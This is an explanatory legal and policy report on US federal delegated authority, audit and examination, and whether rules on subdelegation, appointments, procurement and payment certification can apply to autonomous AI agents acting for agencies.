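# Delegated Authority and Examination in the US Federal Government, and Whether the Rules Apply to Autonomous AI Systems

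## What are delegated authority and examination, and what changes when software acts?

Delegated authority is power that a law gives to one official and that another person exercises on that official's behalf, within stated limits. Most of the US federal government's daily work depends on it. Congress gives a power to a Secretary or agency head, and employees several levels below approve grants, refuse visas, sign contracts or pay claims. Examination is the official check afterward on whether those people followed the rules. Auditors, inspectors general, courts and bank examiners carry it out, using evidence that mostly comes from the people they are examining.

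Congress, the courts and the agencies designed delegated authority and examination around human beings. Federal agencies now report operating more than a thousand AI systems, and some officials would like AI to act without a person approving each step. How far the existing rules would still apply depends on what each one requires of a human decision-maker.

### From the statute to the signature

When a veteran claims disability compensation for hearing loss, section 511 of title 38 of the US Code requires the Secretary of Veterans Affairs to decide the questions of law and fact on which the claim depends. The department receives millions of claims a year, so the Secretary personally decides almost none of them. Section 512 lets the Secretary delegate the power to "such officers and employees as the Secretary may find necessary", and lets them pass it on. A department regulation delegates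 it to the Under Secretary for Benefits and to the claims staff whom the Under Secretary designates. Under this delegation, a rating specialist in a regional office reads the service records and the hearing test, sets a disability percentage and signs the decision.

Subdelegation is the legal term for an official or agency passing on a power that Congress gave it. Congress expressly allowed this for veterans' claims. Where a statute does not address subdelegation, the courts have had to work out who may receive the power.

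The specialist's signature commits the government because of attribution, the legal rule that treats an act as the act of a particular person or body. Section 512 contains such a rule. It gives a decision the same force as one the Secretary made in person, but only if the decision is within the limits of the delegation. Anyone who later contests or audits the decision needs to know what those limits were when it was made, and who held the power.

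### From the signature back to Congress

The nearest check is the supervisor, who samples the specialist's work and can correct it, or retrain or discipline the specialist. A veteran who disagrees with the rating can also ask for a more senior adjudicator to review the claim.

The inspector general comes next, an independent watchdog inside the department who looks for patterns of error, waste and fraud. Graham (2026), in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*, reported that the inspector general's staff at Veterans Affairs inspect health facilities using interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire responses and physical observations, and now review that material with the help of Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Such material is examination evidence in the broad sense, meaning the records, tests and testimony on which an examiner or auditor bases a finding. Auditors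 usually call it "audit evidence" or just "evidence".

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch from outside, on behalf of Congress. Government auditing standards, as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats, require its auditors to gather "sufficient, appropriate evidence" for their conclusions. Without that evidence, they cannot make a finding. GAO spent 18 months auditing how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, handled data at six agencies. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that GAO could not establish how much access DOGE had to the agencies' systems or whether anyone had followed the security rules, and that two agencies disputed its authority to investigate. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*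 (Bracken, 2026) reports that four of the six gave incomplete information, while Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration did not engage at all. Software that keeps excellent records would not have solved this problem, because the obstacle was that human officials did not cooperate.

Courts review individual decisions. Our veteran can appeal to a board inside the department and then to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is independent of the department. The judges review the decision on the administrative record, which is the material the agency had when it decided, rather than deciding the case afresh. Challenges to most other agencies' decisions go to the ordinary federal courts, which work from a record in much the same way.

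Congress both delegates authority and examines how it is used. It wrote the statute, and it can amend it, hold hearings, withhold money or ask questions. In October 2026, the senior minority members of two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on the use of AI to inform military operations, with questions about document retention, vendor contracts and cybersecurity (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). Minority members cannot issue subpoenas on their own, so such a request depends on the administration's willingness to answer. The question about document retention matters because a committee that wants to know what an AI system contributed to a decision has little evidence to examine if nobody kept the system's output.

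### The same pattern in a private bank

Federal examiners also check people who hold no public power. A loan officer at a national bank has authority because the bank's board adopted a lending policy and management gave the officer a limit, say $250,000 per borrower. A supervisor, the bank's loan reviewers and its internal auditors oversee the officer's work. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that supervises national banks, then assess whether the bank is sound and obeys the law.

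The paperwork looks similar in the two settings, but the authority comes from different sources. The rating specialist's authority comes from Congress, and a claimant can challenge how it is used in court. The loan officer's comes from the company's owners. Federal law entitles an applicant whom the bank turns down to the bank's reasons, but the applicant usually has no right to have a judge review the file. A rule that stopped a Secretary from handing decisions to software would not, by itself, stop a bank's board from doing so.

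Auditors also use "examination" in a narrower sense, to mean the type of engagement that gives the highest level of assurance.

### Three things the rules assume about the decision-maker

Delegated authority requires someone to hold the job. Section 512 refers to officers and employees, and the chain of delegation consists of appointments, designations and position descriptions that attach powers to people. Software has none of these, although an agency can give it a user account and a set of permissions.

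The decision-maker must also be able to give reasons. When the department denies a claim, it must tell the veteran what evidence it considered and which requirement the claim failed to meet. If the letter is unclear, a supervisor or an investigator can ask the person who wrote it. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), administrators can follow an odd result from a conventional database query step by step, but the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit may be hard to explain or even reproduce. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that critics of AI in rulemaking worry that agencies will find their decisions harder to explain and defend. People also make up reasons after the event, but investigators can question them under oath, and they risk prosecution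 if they lie.

An agency can suspend or dismiss the specialist, a court can imprison one who takes bribes, and a bank regulator can bar a loan officer from the industry. An agency can switch an AI system off or withdraw its permissions, which stops the harm but punishes nobody. Any deterrent has to work on the people who chose, configured or supervised the system. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, told a conference in October 2026 that "if you're going to give a gun to a child, you are still responsible" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). That is hard to dispute ethically, but it leaves open who is legally responsible, because the people who bought the system, set its permissions and run the program it serves may be three different officials.

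### Four degrees of AI involvement

Federal law has no ready terms for describing how much of a decision software makes. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman (2026) explain in *United States* that no national statute defines an automated administrative decision or gives agencies an explicit legal basis for using AI. GAO counted 94 government-wide AI-related requirements as of July 2025, but its summary of them mostly covers inventories, strategies, research, training and procurement.

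An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions in other systems without a person approving each step. In an example from GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a generative AI system can answer a customer's question about an order, while an agent can also use the seller's other systems to process the return. The *Spotlight* notes that there is no generally agreed definition of an agent. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) describes agents in almost the same words, as systems that operate autonomously to accomplish complex tasks and make decisions as conditions change. Vendors use the term more loosely than GAO does.

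It is more useful to ask what has to happen before the software's output takes effect. There are four degrees, and in the hearing-loss claim they would look like this:

- It drafts. The software summarizes the service records or writes a first version of the letter, and the specialist decides the claim.
- It recommends. The software proposes a disability percentage, which has no effect until the specialist accepts or changes it.
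- It acts unless stopped. The rating takes effect without anyone's approval, but a person is watching and can halt or reverse it.
- It acts alone. The rating takes effect and nobody looks at it unless the veteran appeals or an auditor happens to pick the file.

When the software drafts or recommends, a human still holds the office, can give reasons and can face discipline, at least on paper. When it acts unless someone stops it, the human may have done nothing. When it acts alone, no person has considered the claim, and all three assumptions fail at the moment of decision.

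Federal examples of the lower degrees are easy to find. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) brought in Salesforce's Agentforce software for case summaries and search, according to Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025). Although these tools are called agents, the case summaries they produce are drafts. A Salesforce executive said the agents may not make final decisions or pay out money, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *IRS to roll out Salesforce AI agents following workforce reduction*, but the IRS's own written instructions would be better evidence of these limits than the seller's account. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, a tool uses investment advisers' annual filings to predict which advisers are breaking securities law. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman group it with tools that flag possible fraud for further review, so its role is to recommend.

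At higher levels of autonomy, the evidence is mostly about intentions. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told the same October conference that staff and contract cuts had made a human in the loop "untenable". In Will's account, Rojas wants AI tools to "do the work, and then report back to us", with minimal privileges, strong risk management and continuous monitoring of the networks and the tools. Such a system would fall somewhere between acting unless stopped and acting alone. Network monitoring can catch an agent that exceeds its permissions, but somebody must also read the agent's decisions to catch bad ones made within those permissions.

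### How far federal agencies have gone

The best public source is the yearly inventory of AI "use cases" that civilian agencies send to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The newest edition, for 2025, lists 3,611 use cases, and OMB last updated it on April 14, 2026, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

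That total needs some handling, because a use case can be anything from a plan to a system that the agency has already dropped. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tabulation of OMB's file, breaks it down:

| Stage | Use cases |
|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 |
| Pilot | 440 |
| Deployed | 1,040 |
| Retired | 314 |
| No stage given | 338 |

The growth rate is even less certain. Government Executive reports a rise of 105 percent from an early 2024 count of 1,757. The rise from the later count of 2,133 is 69 percent, which is the figure Brookings gives. Some of even that smaller increase comes from fuller disclosure. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and that its spokeswoman attributed the jump to reporting changes rather than any major change in use.

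Agencies labeled 445 of the use cases high-impact, OMB's term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety. Of these, 215 are at Veterans Affairs. The label reflects the stakes of a use but reveals little about how autonomous the software is. One of the department's high-impact entries summarizes clinical data, a drafting task. Another is called "AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement", which suggests software that acts on what it detects, though a title is weak evidence of how it works. Agencies also listed 110 uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but that they decided were not, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that this test is "extremely narrow".

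The inventory is also weak on safeguards. AI Analytics found that only 37 of the 445 high-impact entries list a fail-safe already in place and only 16 list an established appeal process, while about seven in ten have no answer to those questions. Some of the blanks are allowed, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires answers only for fully deployed high-impact systems. But even among deployed high-impact systems, Brookings found that more than 85 percent lacked some of the required information.

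The breakdowns of the 3,611 published by FedScoop, Government Executive and AI Analytics do not show how many are agents, and neither do GAO's recent counts. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that agencies' use of all kinds of AI more than doubled over the same period. Those figures are two years old and count technologies, not degrees of autonomy.

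Even if every agency filled in OMB's form, it would not show whether a person approves an AI system's output before it takes effect, or which official is responsible for the system. The form has a multiple-choice field for "AI Classification" but no field for either of these. The closest it comes to identifying an official is a contact email address, which agencies may replace with a general one in the public version. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not report to the inventory, and Brookings notes that it also leaves out AI deployed through DOGE.

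Some of the software most likely to act on its own may not have an entry. OMB lets agencies report 20 common commercial uses collectively, without describing each system, if none is high-impact. Most are office tasks such as summarizing reports or transcribing meetings, but the list also includes booking travel, managing social media posts and implementing security controls on information systems. In each of those three uses, the software may be acting in the agency's name.

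## Who may hold delegated federal power, and could software be one of them?

Like section 512, the other main federal rules on who may receive delegated power refer to officials and employees, so software cannot receive it under those rules. An official may use software, however, and the main legal difficulty is determining when that use amounts to delegating the decision to the software. Four bodies of law are relevant: the rules on subdelegation, the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the limits on giving government power to private bodies, and the procurement rules that reserve some work for federal employees.

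### Passing power down the hierarchy

Section 301 of title 3 of the U.S. Code gives the President general authority to delegate functions to the head of any department or agency, or to any other executive branch official whose appointment requires Senate confirmation. The designation must be in writing and published in the Federal Register. The President can revoke it at any time and remains responsible for what the official does. Executive orders determine how far officials may redelegate these functions. A 1951 order, as amended, gives the Secretary of the Interior a list of presidential functions and lets the Secretary delegate some of them, but only to the Deputy Secretary.

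An AI agent could not qualify under section 301, because it heads no department and the Senate cannot confirm it. The next section, the U.S. Code's *Scope of delegation of functions* (2024), preserves any "existing or inherent right" to delegate the President has apart from the statute. Only a bold reading of those words would include a right to delegate to something that is not an official.

The general statute on delegation by agency heads, section 302 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, lets them delegate to "subordinate officials", but only for personnel matters and the publication of notices. Their other authority to delegate comes from statutes on particular programs, such as section 512 of title 38 for veterans' claims, and from reorganization plans that moved departments' functions to their heads and let the heads delegate to subordinates.

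The leading case on subdelegation under a statute that does not address it is the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which parts of the local telephone network the established companies had to share with new competitors. That depended on whether a competitor would be "impaired" without access, which varied by market. The FCC lacked the information to judge each market, so it gave much of the job to state utility commissions.

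The court held this unlawful. An official may subdelegate to a subordinate federal officer or agency unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise. But an agency may subdelegate to an outside party, whether a company or a state government, only if there is affirmative evidence that Congress authorized it.

Judge Stephen Williams, who wrote the opinion, gave two reasons. The public may not know whom to hold to account for an outsider's decision, whereas the agency clearly remains responsible for what its subordinates decide. Outsiders are also more likely to pursue goals that differ from the agency's, a problem the court called "policy drift".

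The FCC had kept some control. It told the states to end compulsory sharing wherever a market had at least three competitors besides the established company, and it promised to step in if a state did nothing for nine months. Anyone unhappy with a state's decision could ask the FCC for a ruling. This did not persuade the judges, because the states had almost complete freedom to define the market in which they counted competitors, and the FCC had not committed to answering requests for a ruling.

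The D.C. Circuit did allow agencies to use some outside help. An agency may make another body's approval a condition of its own, as when the superintendent of the Fire Island seashore gave vehicle permits only to people who had a similar permit from the neighboring town. It may hire a contractor to collect facts. An earlier court allowed an agency to pay a private firm to survey residential treatment centers because the agency still decided which ones to certify. An agency may also take advice if it makes the final decision and does not "rubber-stamp" the advice.

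Stephenson, in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, adds that facts supplied by an outsider may even settle the matter, as long as the outsider does not make the discretionary judgments that Congress gave the agency. Stephenson was Williams's law clerk that term and admires the opinion, but concedes that the cases may not divide quite as neatly as the opinion suggests.

### What agencies do in practice

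The presumption in favor of subordinates rests on the idea that the agency's leaders remain in charge, but often they pay little attention. Feinstein and Nou, in *Submerged Independent Agencies*, gathered 5,549 subdelegations that agencies had published in the Federal Register between June 1979 and August 2019. Using hand-coding and a text classifier, they identified 3,358 that gave someone governmental power to use without the delegator's assent or review. That count is approximate because the classifier made some mistakes. Political appointees made 99 percent of these delegations, and career civil servants received 59 percent.

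Agencies rarely revoke delegations. In a random sample of 200, Feinstein and Nou found only two in which the delegator expressly kept the right to also use the power. They looked only at the Federal Register entry that made each delegation, and some departments reserve authority in a separate blanket rule, so the true number is probably higher.

Nou explains in *Subdelegating Powers* that these delegations usually carry "signature authority", the right to approve an agency action without review by anyone higher up. At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), more than 376 rules delegate power to staff. A former commissioner warned newcomers that they might read about a "Commission action" in a newspaper and have no idea what it was. Some delegations are hard for outsiders to find because agencies such as the Consumer Product Safety Commission record them only in internal documents.

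Delegation can also have a political motive. Feinstein and Nou's *Strategic subdelegation* found that appointees give more power to civil servants whose views are close to their own, particularly in the last months before the other party takes over. Their successors then find the delegations difficult to undo.

A critic therefore cannot object to an AI agent merely because no political appointee would review its decisions, since people already hold thousands of powers without such review. The finding that delegations persist is more worrying. If agencies treated software's permission to act like any other delegation, few later officials might reconsider it. This is an inference from how agencies handle delegations to people, but the incentives look similar.

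Nou argues that agency heads delegate final decisions partly to motivate subordinates, who will work harder to gather information if they know their judgment will stand. This reason does not apply to software, which does not need to be motivated. Reserving the final decision for a person takes staff time but does not make the software's work worse.

### Is an AI agent a subordinate or an outsider?

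An AI agent is not a "subordinate federal officer or agency", so the presumption in favor of subdelegation does not obviously cover it. But an agent that runs on the agency's own systems, under the agency's instructions, is not much like a state utility commission either. Because neither category fits well, the court's two reasons are a better guide here.

Accountability is a reason to treat the agent as a subordinate. If Veterans Affairs ran an agent that denied claims, the public would know the decisions were the department's, though it might be harder to identify the responsible official within it.

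Policy drift is more of a problem. A rating specialist can also stray from the department's policy, but one specialist handles a limited number of claims, and a supervisor checks a sample of them. An agent could make the same mistake in every regional office on the same day. However, the department could test the agent on thousands of old claims before giving it a new one, which no employer can do with a new hire. Whether the agent poses more risk than a person depends on whether the department does this testing.

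An agency can avoid the dispute by keeping its software within the kinds of help the D.C. Circuit allowed. Software that drafts or recommends is gathering facts or giving advice. If the specialist accepts every recommendation without opening the file, the agency is rubber-stamping, though that is difficult to prove from a signed decision, as the litigation over cancelled humanities grants has shown. An agency could also make passing a software check one of several conditions, for example by processing an online application only if the applicant's photograph matches an identity document. The condition must be reasonably connected to the decision and cannot determine almost all of it.

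Software that acts unless someone stops it looks much more like the FCC's scheme. The court described the FCC's oversight of the states as "neither timely nor assured". That description would also fit an office whose staff receive a weekly report on what a software agent has already done.

### Officers of the United States

The Appointments Clause, in Article II of the Constitution, governs how people become "Officers of the United States". The President nominates principal officers, such as department heads, and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let the President, a court or a department head appoint inferior officers without Senate confirmation. The clause does not cover ordinary employees.

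The line between officers and employees comes from cases such as the Supreme Court's *Lucia v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018). An officer is an individual who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises "significant authority" under federal law. The SEC's administrative law judges met that test because they took testimony, conducted trials, ruled on evidence and could enforce orders to produce documents. The SEC had not appointed them as the Appointments Clause requires, so Lucia, an investment adviser who had lost before one of them, won a new hearing before someone else. According to a law firm's note, *Lucia v. SEC*, the justices declined to define "significant authority" any further because these judges were virtually identical to Tax Court judges whom the Court had already held to be officers.

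Two later cases are about supervision. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges appointed as inferior officers could not make final decisions that no superior in the executive branch could review. As a remedy, it gave the director of the patent office discretion to review those decisions. *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025) concerned 16 volunteer experts who grade preventive health services such as cancer screening. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, most health insurers must cover any service graded A or B at no cost to the patient. The Court held, six to three, that the volunteers were inferior officers whom the Secretary of Health and Human Services could lawfully appoint. The Secretary could remove them at will and could block a grade before it took effect. Drawing on *Arthrex*, the majority added that discretion to review decisions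 was enough, and that the Secretary "need not review every decision".

Before 2010, those volunteers were not officers, because their grades were only advice. They became officers when Congress made the grades binding on insurers, although their task of reviewing the scientific evidence stayed the same. The same reasoning would apply to software. A model that grades screening tests is a research aid as long as doctors are free to ignore it. If insurers had to follow its grades, someone would be exercising significant authority, and a court would want to know who that was.

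According to The Regulatory Review's *Expert Officers Under Political Supervision* (2025), the government at first tried to avoid this question by arguing that the volunteers were mere employees and that the statute made their ratings binding, much as a regulation can adopt a private organization's technical standard. It dropped the argument on appeal. An agency defending an AI system might similarly claim that the official's rule gives the outputs their force and that the software exercises no authority. That argument works reasonably well for a technical standard, which the official can read before adopting it, but badly for decisions that the software will make next year about people who have not yet applied.

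The test in *Lucia* is awkward to apply to an AI agent, because software is not an individual and cannot hold a position. The better conclusion is that only a properly appointed person may exercise significant authority, so an AI agent may help that person but may not exercise the authority itself. On this view, a fully automated SEC judge would be unconstitutional. If the Appointments Clause did not apply to software, an agency could escape it by replacing an officer with a machine, which would defeat the clause's purpose of giving the President and department heads a central role in choosing who exercises executive power.

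Employees whom the clause does not cover still do much of the routine federal work, including most claims processing, and the clause would not stop software from taking over those tasks. It is uncertain exactly whom the clause covers, even among people. Feinstein and Nou think the delegated power that many civil servants now hold is open to constitutional challenge.

The two kinds of supervision in *Braidwood*, removal and review, do not apply equally well to AI agents. The power to remove an officer works because of what the Supreme Court, quoting an earlier case, called the officer's "presumed desire to avoid removal". An agency can withdraw an AI agent, but the law has no basis for presuming that the prospect of withdrawal affects the agent's next decision. The power to review and block decisions applies much better. Under an existing regulation, a federal committee's vaccine recommendations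 have no effect on insurance coverage until the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopts them. An agency could similarly hold an AI agent's decisions until an official adopts them. Even so, these cases concern the rank of people whom the government had appointed. They do not establish that something with no appointment may make decisions as long as a Secretary could have intervened.

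### Private delegates and vendors' models

The rule in the FCC case concerns what Congress has authorized, while a separate constitutional doctrine limits the power Congress can give to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal could agree with miners' representatives on maximum working hours that would bind every other producer. The Court objected that private companies would be regulating their own competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court accepted a revised scheme in which industry boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

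*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) was a closer case. The FCC makes telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for groups such as rural and low-income customers. Each quarter a private nonprofit company estimates how much the fund will need, and the estimate helps determine the rate the telephone companies pay. Under the FCC's rules, the figures count as approved if the commission takes no action within 14 days. The challengers argued that a private company was in effect setting a tax. The Court disagreed, six to three, because the company worked under the FCC's rules and the FCC kept the authority to decide.

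This is the strongest support in the case law for letting software act unless someone stops it, but the facts limit how far it extends. The company was estimating costs under detailed rules, and the commission had a fixed period to review a single set of figures. An official with 14 days to review 40,000 benefit decisions would have the same formal authority but could exercise much less of it.

The vendor of an AI model usually has little in common with the coal producers. It sells access to the model and does not know that a particular veteran has filed a claim. It is not regulating a competitor, and it normally gains nothing from a low disability rating.

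The resemblance grows as the vendor keeps more control. Suppose the vendor hosts the agent, writes its detailed instructions and updates the model whenever it likes. An update that made the agent give less weight to private doctors' opinions would change the outcome of claims across the country without anyone at Veterans Affairs having chosen the change. If the contract also paid the vendor a share of the savings, the vendor would have a financial interest in denials, and the objection in *Carter Coal* would apply strongly.

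An agency can prevent most of this by controlling the instructions, testing each update before using it and paying a fee that does not depend on outcomes. Those steps would probably satisfy the constitutional doctrine, but they might not be enough for the D.C. Circuit, which requires affirmative evidence that Congress authorized an outsider to make the decision, however well the agency supervises that outsider.

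### Work that only federal employees may do

Procurement law reserves inherently governmental functions for federal employees. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 (FAIR Act), which requires agencies to list their activities that are *not* inherently governmental, defines such a function as work "so intimately related to the public interest" that it requires "performance by Federal Government employees". The definition includes using discretion in applying federal authority and making value judgments about matters such as payments and entitlements. It normally excludes gathering information, advising officials and routine internal services such as mail.

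The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government-wide rulebook for buying goods and services, prohibits agencies from contracting out inherently governmental functions. The FAIR Act itself contains no such prohibition. The rule was long in subpart 7.5, but the government began rewriting the regulation in 2025, so older citations may not match the current numbering. Traditional examples of these functions include deciding agency policy, approving federal licenses and awarding contracts, which contracting officers do under written warrants.

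Read literally, the phrase "Federal Government employees" rules out software and contractors alike. But Congress was concerned with outsourcing in 1998, and the procurement rule applies only where there is a contract. This leads to odd distinctions between arrangements that would treat a veteran's claim identically. If a company supplied an agent that decided who was entitled to benefits, it would be selling the government decisions, which the rule appears to forbid. If the agency bought the same software and its own staff ran it, the agency could argue that it had bought a product and that its employees were still performing the function. If the agency built the agent itself, the rule would not apply because there would be no contract.

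A 2011 policy letter from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of OMB, has a more useful test. It lets a contractor exercise some discretion if agency guidance already sets the range of acceptable decisions and an official provides meaningful oversight and, where necessary, final approval. Agencies could apply this test to AI agents with few changes. They would have to write down the range of permitted decisions before turning an agent on, and give a named person enough time and authority to overrule it. However, the letter was written about contractors, and a claimant could not sue an agency for ignoring it.

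### Tool or delegate?

People who defend automated decisions usually say that software is a tool, and that an official who uses a calculator has not delegated anything to it. On this view, an official who adopts an AI agent decides a whole class of cases in advance, and the agent carries out that decision. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr made an influential argument of this sort in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). They argued that the designers of a machine-learning system have to state its objective in mathematical terms, so its instructions are more precise than those Congress usually gives an agency.

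The opposing view is that software does a delegate's job, whatever it is called, if it chooses between outcomes that the law leaves open and no official considers the case. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, treats AI systems as possible delegates and borrows safeguards from administrative law. Caputo proposes that delegations to AI should have narrow purposes, that some subjects might be off limits, and that the systems should have to give reasons and take public input into account. The paper focuses on decisions about how to govern AI, such as setting the thresholds that trigger a safety evaluation, and draws mainly on how Congress and the courts control agencies. It is a good source of ideas for limiting an AI delegate, but it does not show that federal law recognizes one.

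Each view is right about part of the hearing-loss claim. Once Veterans Affairs accepts that military service caused the hearing loss, its regulations normally fix the disability percentage using two tables. The specialist uses the first table to convert the test results for each ear into a numeral, and the second to convert the two numerals into a percentage. Software could do this alone and the tool argument would hold, because the Secretary made all the choices by adopting the tables and any competent person would reach the same answer.

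Deciding whether service caused the hearing loss takes more judgment. One doctor may blame artillery fire and another may blame age. The specialist has to weigh the two opinions, and if the evidence is roughly balanced, the law gives the veteran the benefit of the doubt. No official has decided in advance how persuasive the second doctor is. If an agent decides the point, no official has made the choice, even if the agent is called a tool.

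Another problem with the tool argument is that it would have let the FCC call the state commissions its tools, since the FCC wrote the criteria, set the numerical triggers and kept a power to step in. The D.C. Circuit looked at who made the "crucial decisions", including how to apply a general standard to local facts. An agent that weighs medical opinions does the same kind of work. Coglianese and Lehr's point about mathematical precision is also weaker for today's agents than for the systems they had in mind. An agency that builds an agent on a general-purpose model gives the model written instructions, much as it would a new employee, rather than a formula for deciding claims, and the model has to interpret those instructions.

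The delegate argument can also go too far. Almost all software makes some choices that no official considers, such as a spam filter determining which emails reach a claims office. If each such choice were a subdelegation, agencies would need permission from Congress for programs they have used for decades. And calling an agent a delegate does not make the delegation lawful.

It seems more sensible to ask how much the officials' rules left to decide, and whether an official had a realistic chance to change the result before it took effect. On that approach, an agent could apply the rating tables by itself, organize the medical evidence, and propose a finding on what caused the hearing loss. If it denied claims by itself based on the cause of the hearing loss, the department would risk the same outcome as the FCC, whose order the court vacated to the extent that it delegated the decision to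 others. Approvals carry less legal risk, because a veteran who wins has no reason to sue, although auditors might still object to the payments.

Congress could remove much of the doubt by expressly authorizing automated decisions, as some other countries have done. That would answer the subdelegation objection, but it would not help where the decision requires an officer of the United States, because Congress cannot waive the Appointments Clause.

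## Who answers when software spends public money?

Federal law holds officials more strictly accountable for spending money than for almost anything else they do. A contracting officer commits the government to buy something. A certifying officer later vouches that the payment is lawful and correct, and may have to repay it personally if it is not. An AI agent could do the repetitive paperwork in both jobs, but neither officer can delegate responsibility for it.

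### The contracting officer's warrant

Only contracting officers may sign, administer or terminate contracts for the government. The agency head or a designee appoints them in writing on a certificate usually called a warrant. The warrant states any limits on the officer's authority beyond those already in law, most often a maximum dollar value. The agency can end the appointment by letter, but not retroactively.

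These rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which exists in two versions while a rewrite that began in 2025 continues. Agencies have been adopting the new, shorter text, the *FAR Overhaul*, through formal deviations. For example, the Department of Commerce (2025) used one to give its contracting officers new language for parts 1 to 53. OMB (2026) has since announced the first of three sets of proposed rules to put the overhaul into the regulation itself. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* reports that the comment period ran to July 23, 2026, and that no date has been set for final rules.

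Neither version lets software hold a warrant. The regulation defines a contracting officer as a person, and appointments depend on training. Micro-purchases are small buys, now generally up to $15,000, that staff often make with a government charge card. Even for these, under the overhauled text, agency heads are to give the authority to employees or members of the armed forces who will use what they buy.

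A sentence in the overhaul could encourage automation by letting acquisition staff assume they may use any practice that serves the government's interests, as long as the regulation does not address it and no other law or order prohibits it. An office could rely on that sentence to let an AI agent search for suppliers, compare quotes and draft an order, but not to let it sign the order, because the regulation addresses who signs.

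### Apparent authority

If a private company leads someone to believe that its employee has authority to make a deal, it often has to honor that deal. This rule, called apparent authority, does not bind the federal government. The leading case is *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947). The Merrill brothers, Idaho farmers, applied to a local committee acting for a government-owned insurer to cover 460 acres of spring wheat. They told the committee that they were reseeding 400 of those acres on winter wheat land. The committee assured them that the whole crop qualified, but a published regulation excluded reseeded land. Drought destroyed most of the crop, and the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the insurer did not have to pay.

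The majority put the risk on anyone who deals with the government. That person must find out whether an official is acting within the limits of the official's authority, even if the official does not know those limits. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to expect farmers to know what was in the Federal Register. The majority also considered the result harsh, but thought courts had to respect the conditions Congress sets for paying out public money.

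The rule applies easily to AI agents. A supplier could not recover merely by showing that the agent had a valid login and that the agency had paid for its earlier orders. The supplier would also find it harder to protect itself. It can ask a human officer for a copy of the warrant and check that the limit covers the price, but the warrant does not show whether the officer or the software placed the order.

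### Approving an unauthorized order afterward

An agency that wants to keep what it received can sometimes pay for it through ratification, in which an official with the necessary authority approves the commitment after the event. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *1.602-3 Ratification of unauthorized commitments*, the head of the contracting activity, who runs a buying organization, may ratify or may delegate the power, but no lower than the chief of the contracting office. The main conditions are:

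- The government has accepted the goods or services, or benefits in some other way.
- The contract would have been proper if an authorized contracting officer had made it.
- A contracting officer finds the price fair and reasonable and recommends payment, and a government lawyer normally has to agree.
- Money was available at the time of the commitment and still is.

The overhauled text is slightly stricter. The lawyer must always agree, and a benefit that the government merely expects to receive no longer counts.

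Agencies add their own rules. EPA, the environmental regulator, sends every ratification of $25,000 or more to its senior procurement executive. *301.602-3 Ratification of unauthorized commitments*, a Department of Health and Human Services rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, calls for a written document that clearly states the intention to ratify. Under such a rule, an official who receives a weekly log of an AI agent's orders and does not object has not ratified any of them.

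### The officer who certifies the payment

When the supplier's invoice arrives, a certifying officer must certify a voucher, the document that requests payment. Under 31 U.S.C. § 3528, the officer is responsible for the facts in the voucher and its supporting records, for the arithmetic, and for the legality of the payment. The officer must repay any payment that proves illegal, improper or incorrect because of an inaccurate or misleading certification. GAO's *Transportation Security Administration's Proposed Time and Attendance System* (2002) describes this liability as strict, meaning that it arises automatically when the improper payment is made, without anyone having to prove that the officer was careless.

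The statute allows relief on two grounds. The first is that the officer relied on official records and could not have discovered the truth with reasonable diligence. The second is that the government took on the obligation in good faith and received something of value, provided no statute specifically prohibited the payment.

An officer with doubts can also ask the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, for a decision before paying. In GAO's *Responsibilities and Liabilities of Certifying Officers* (1975), the Comptroller General said that following such a decision was the officer's only complete protection, and held that the agency general counsel's conclusions did not bind the officer.

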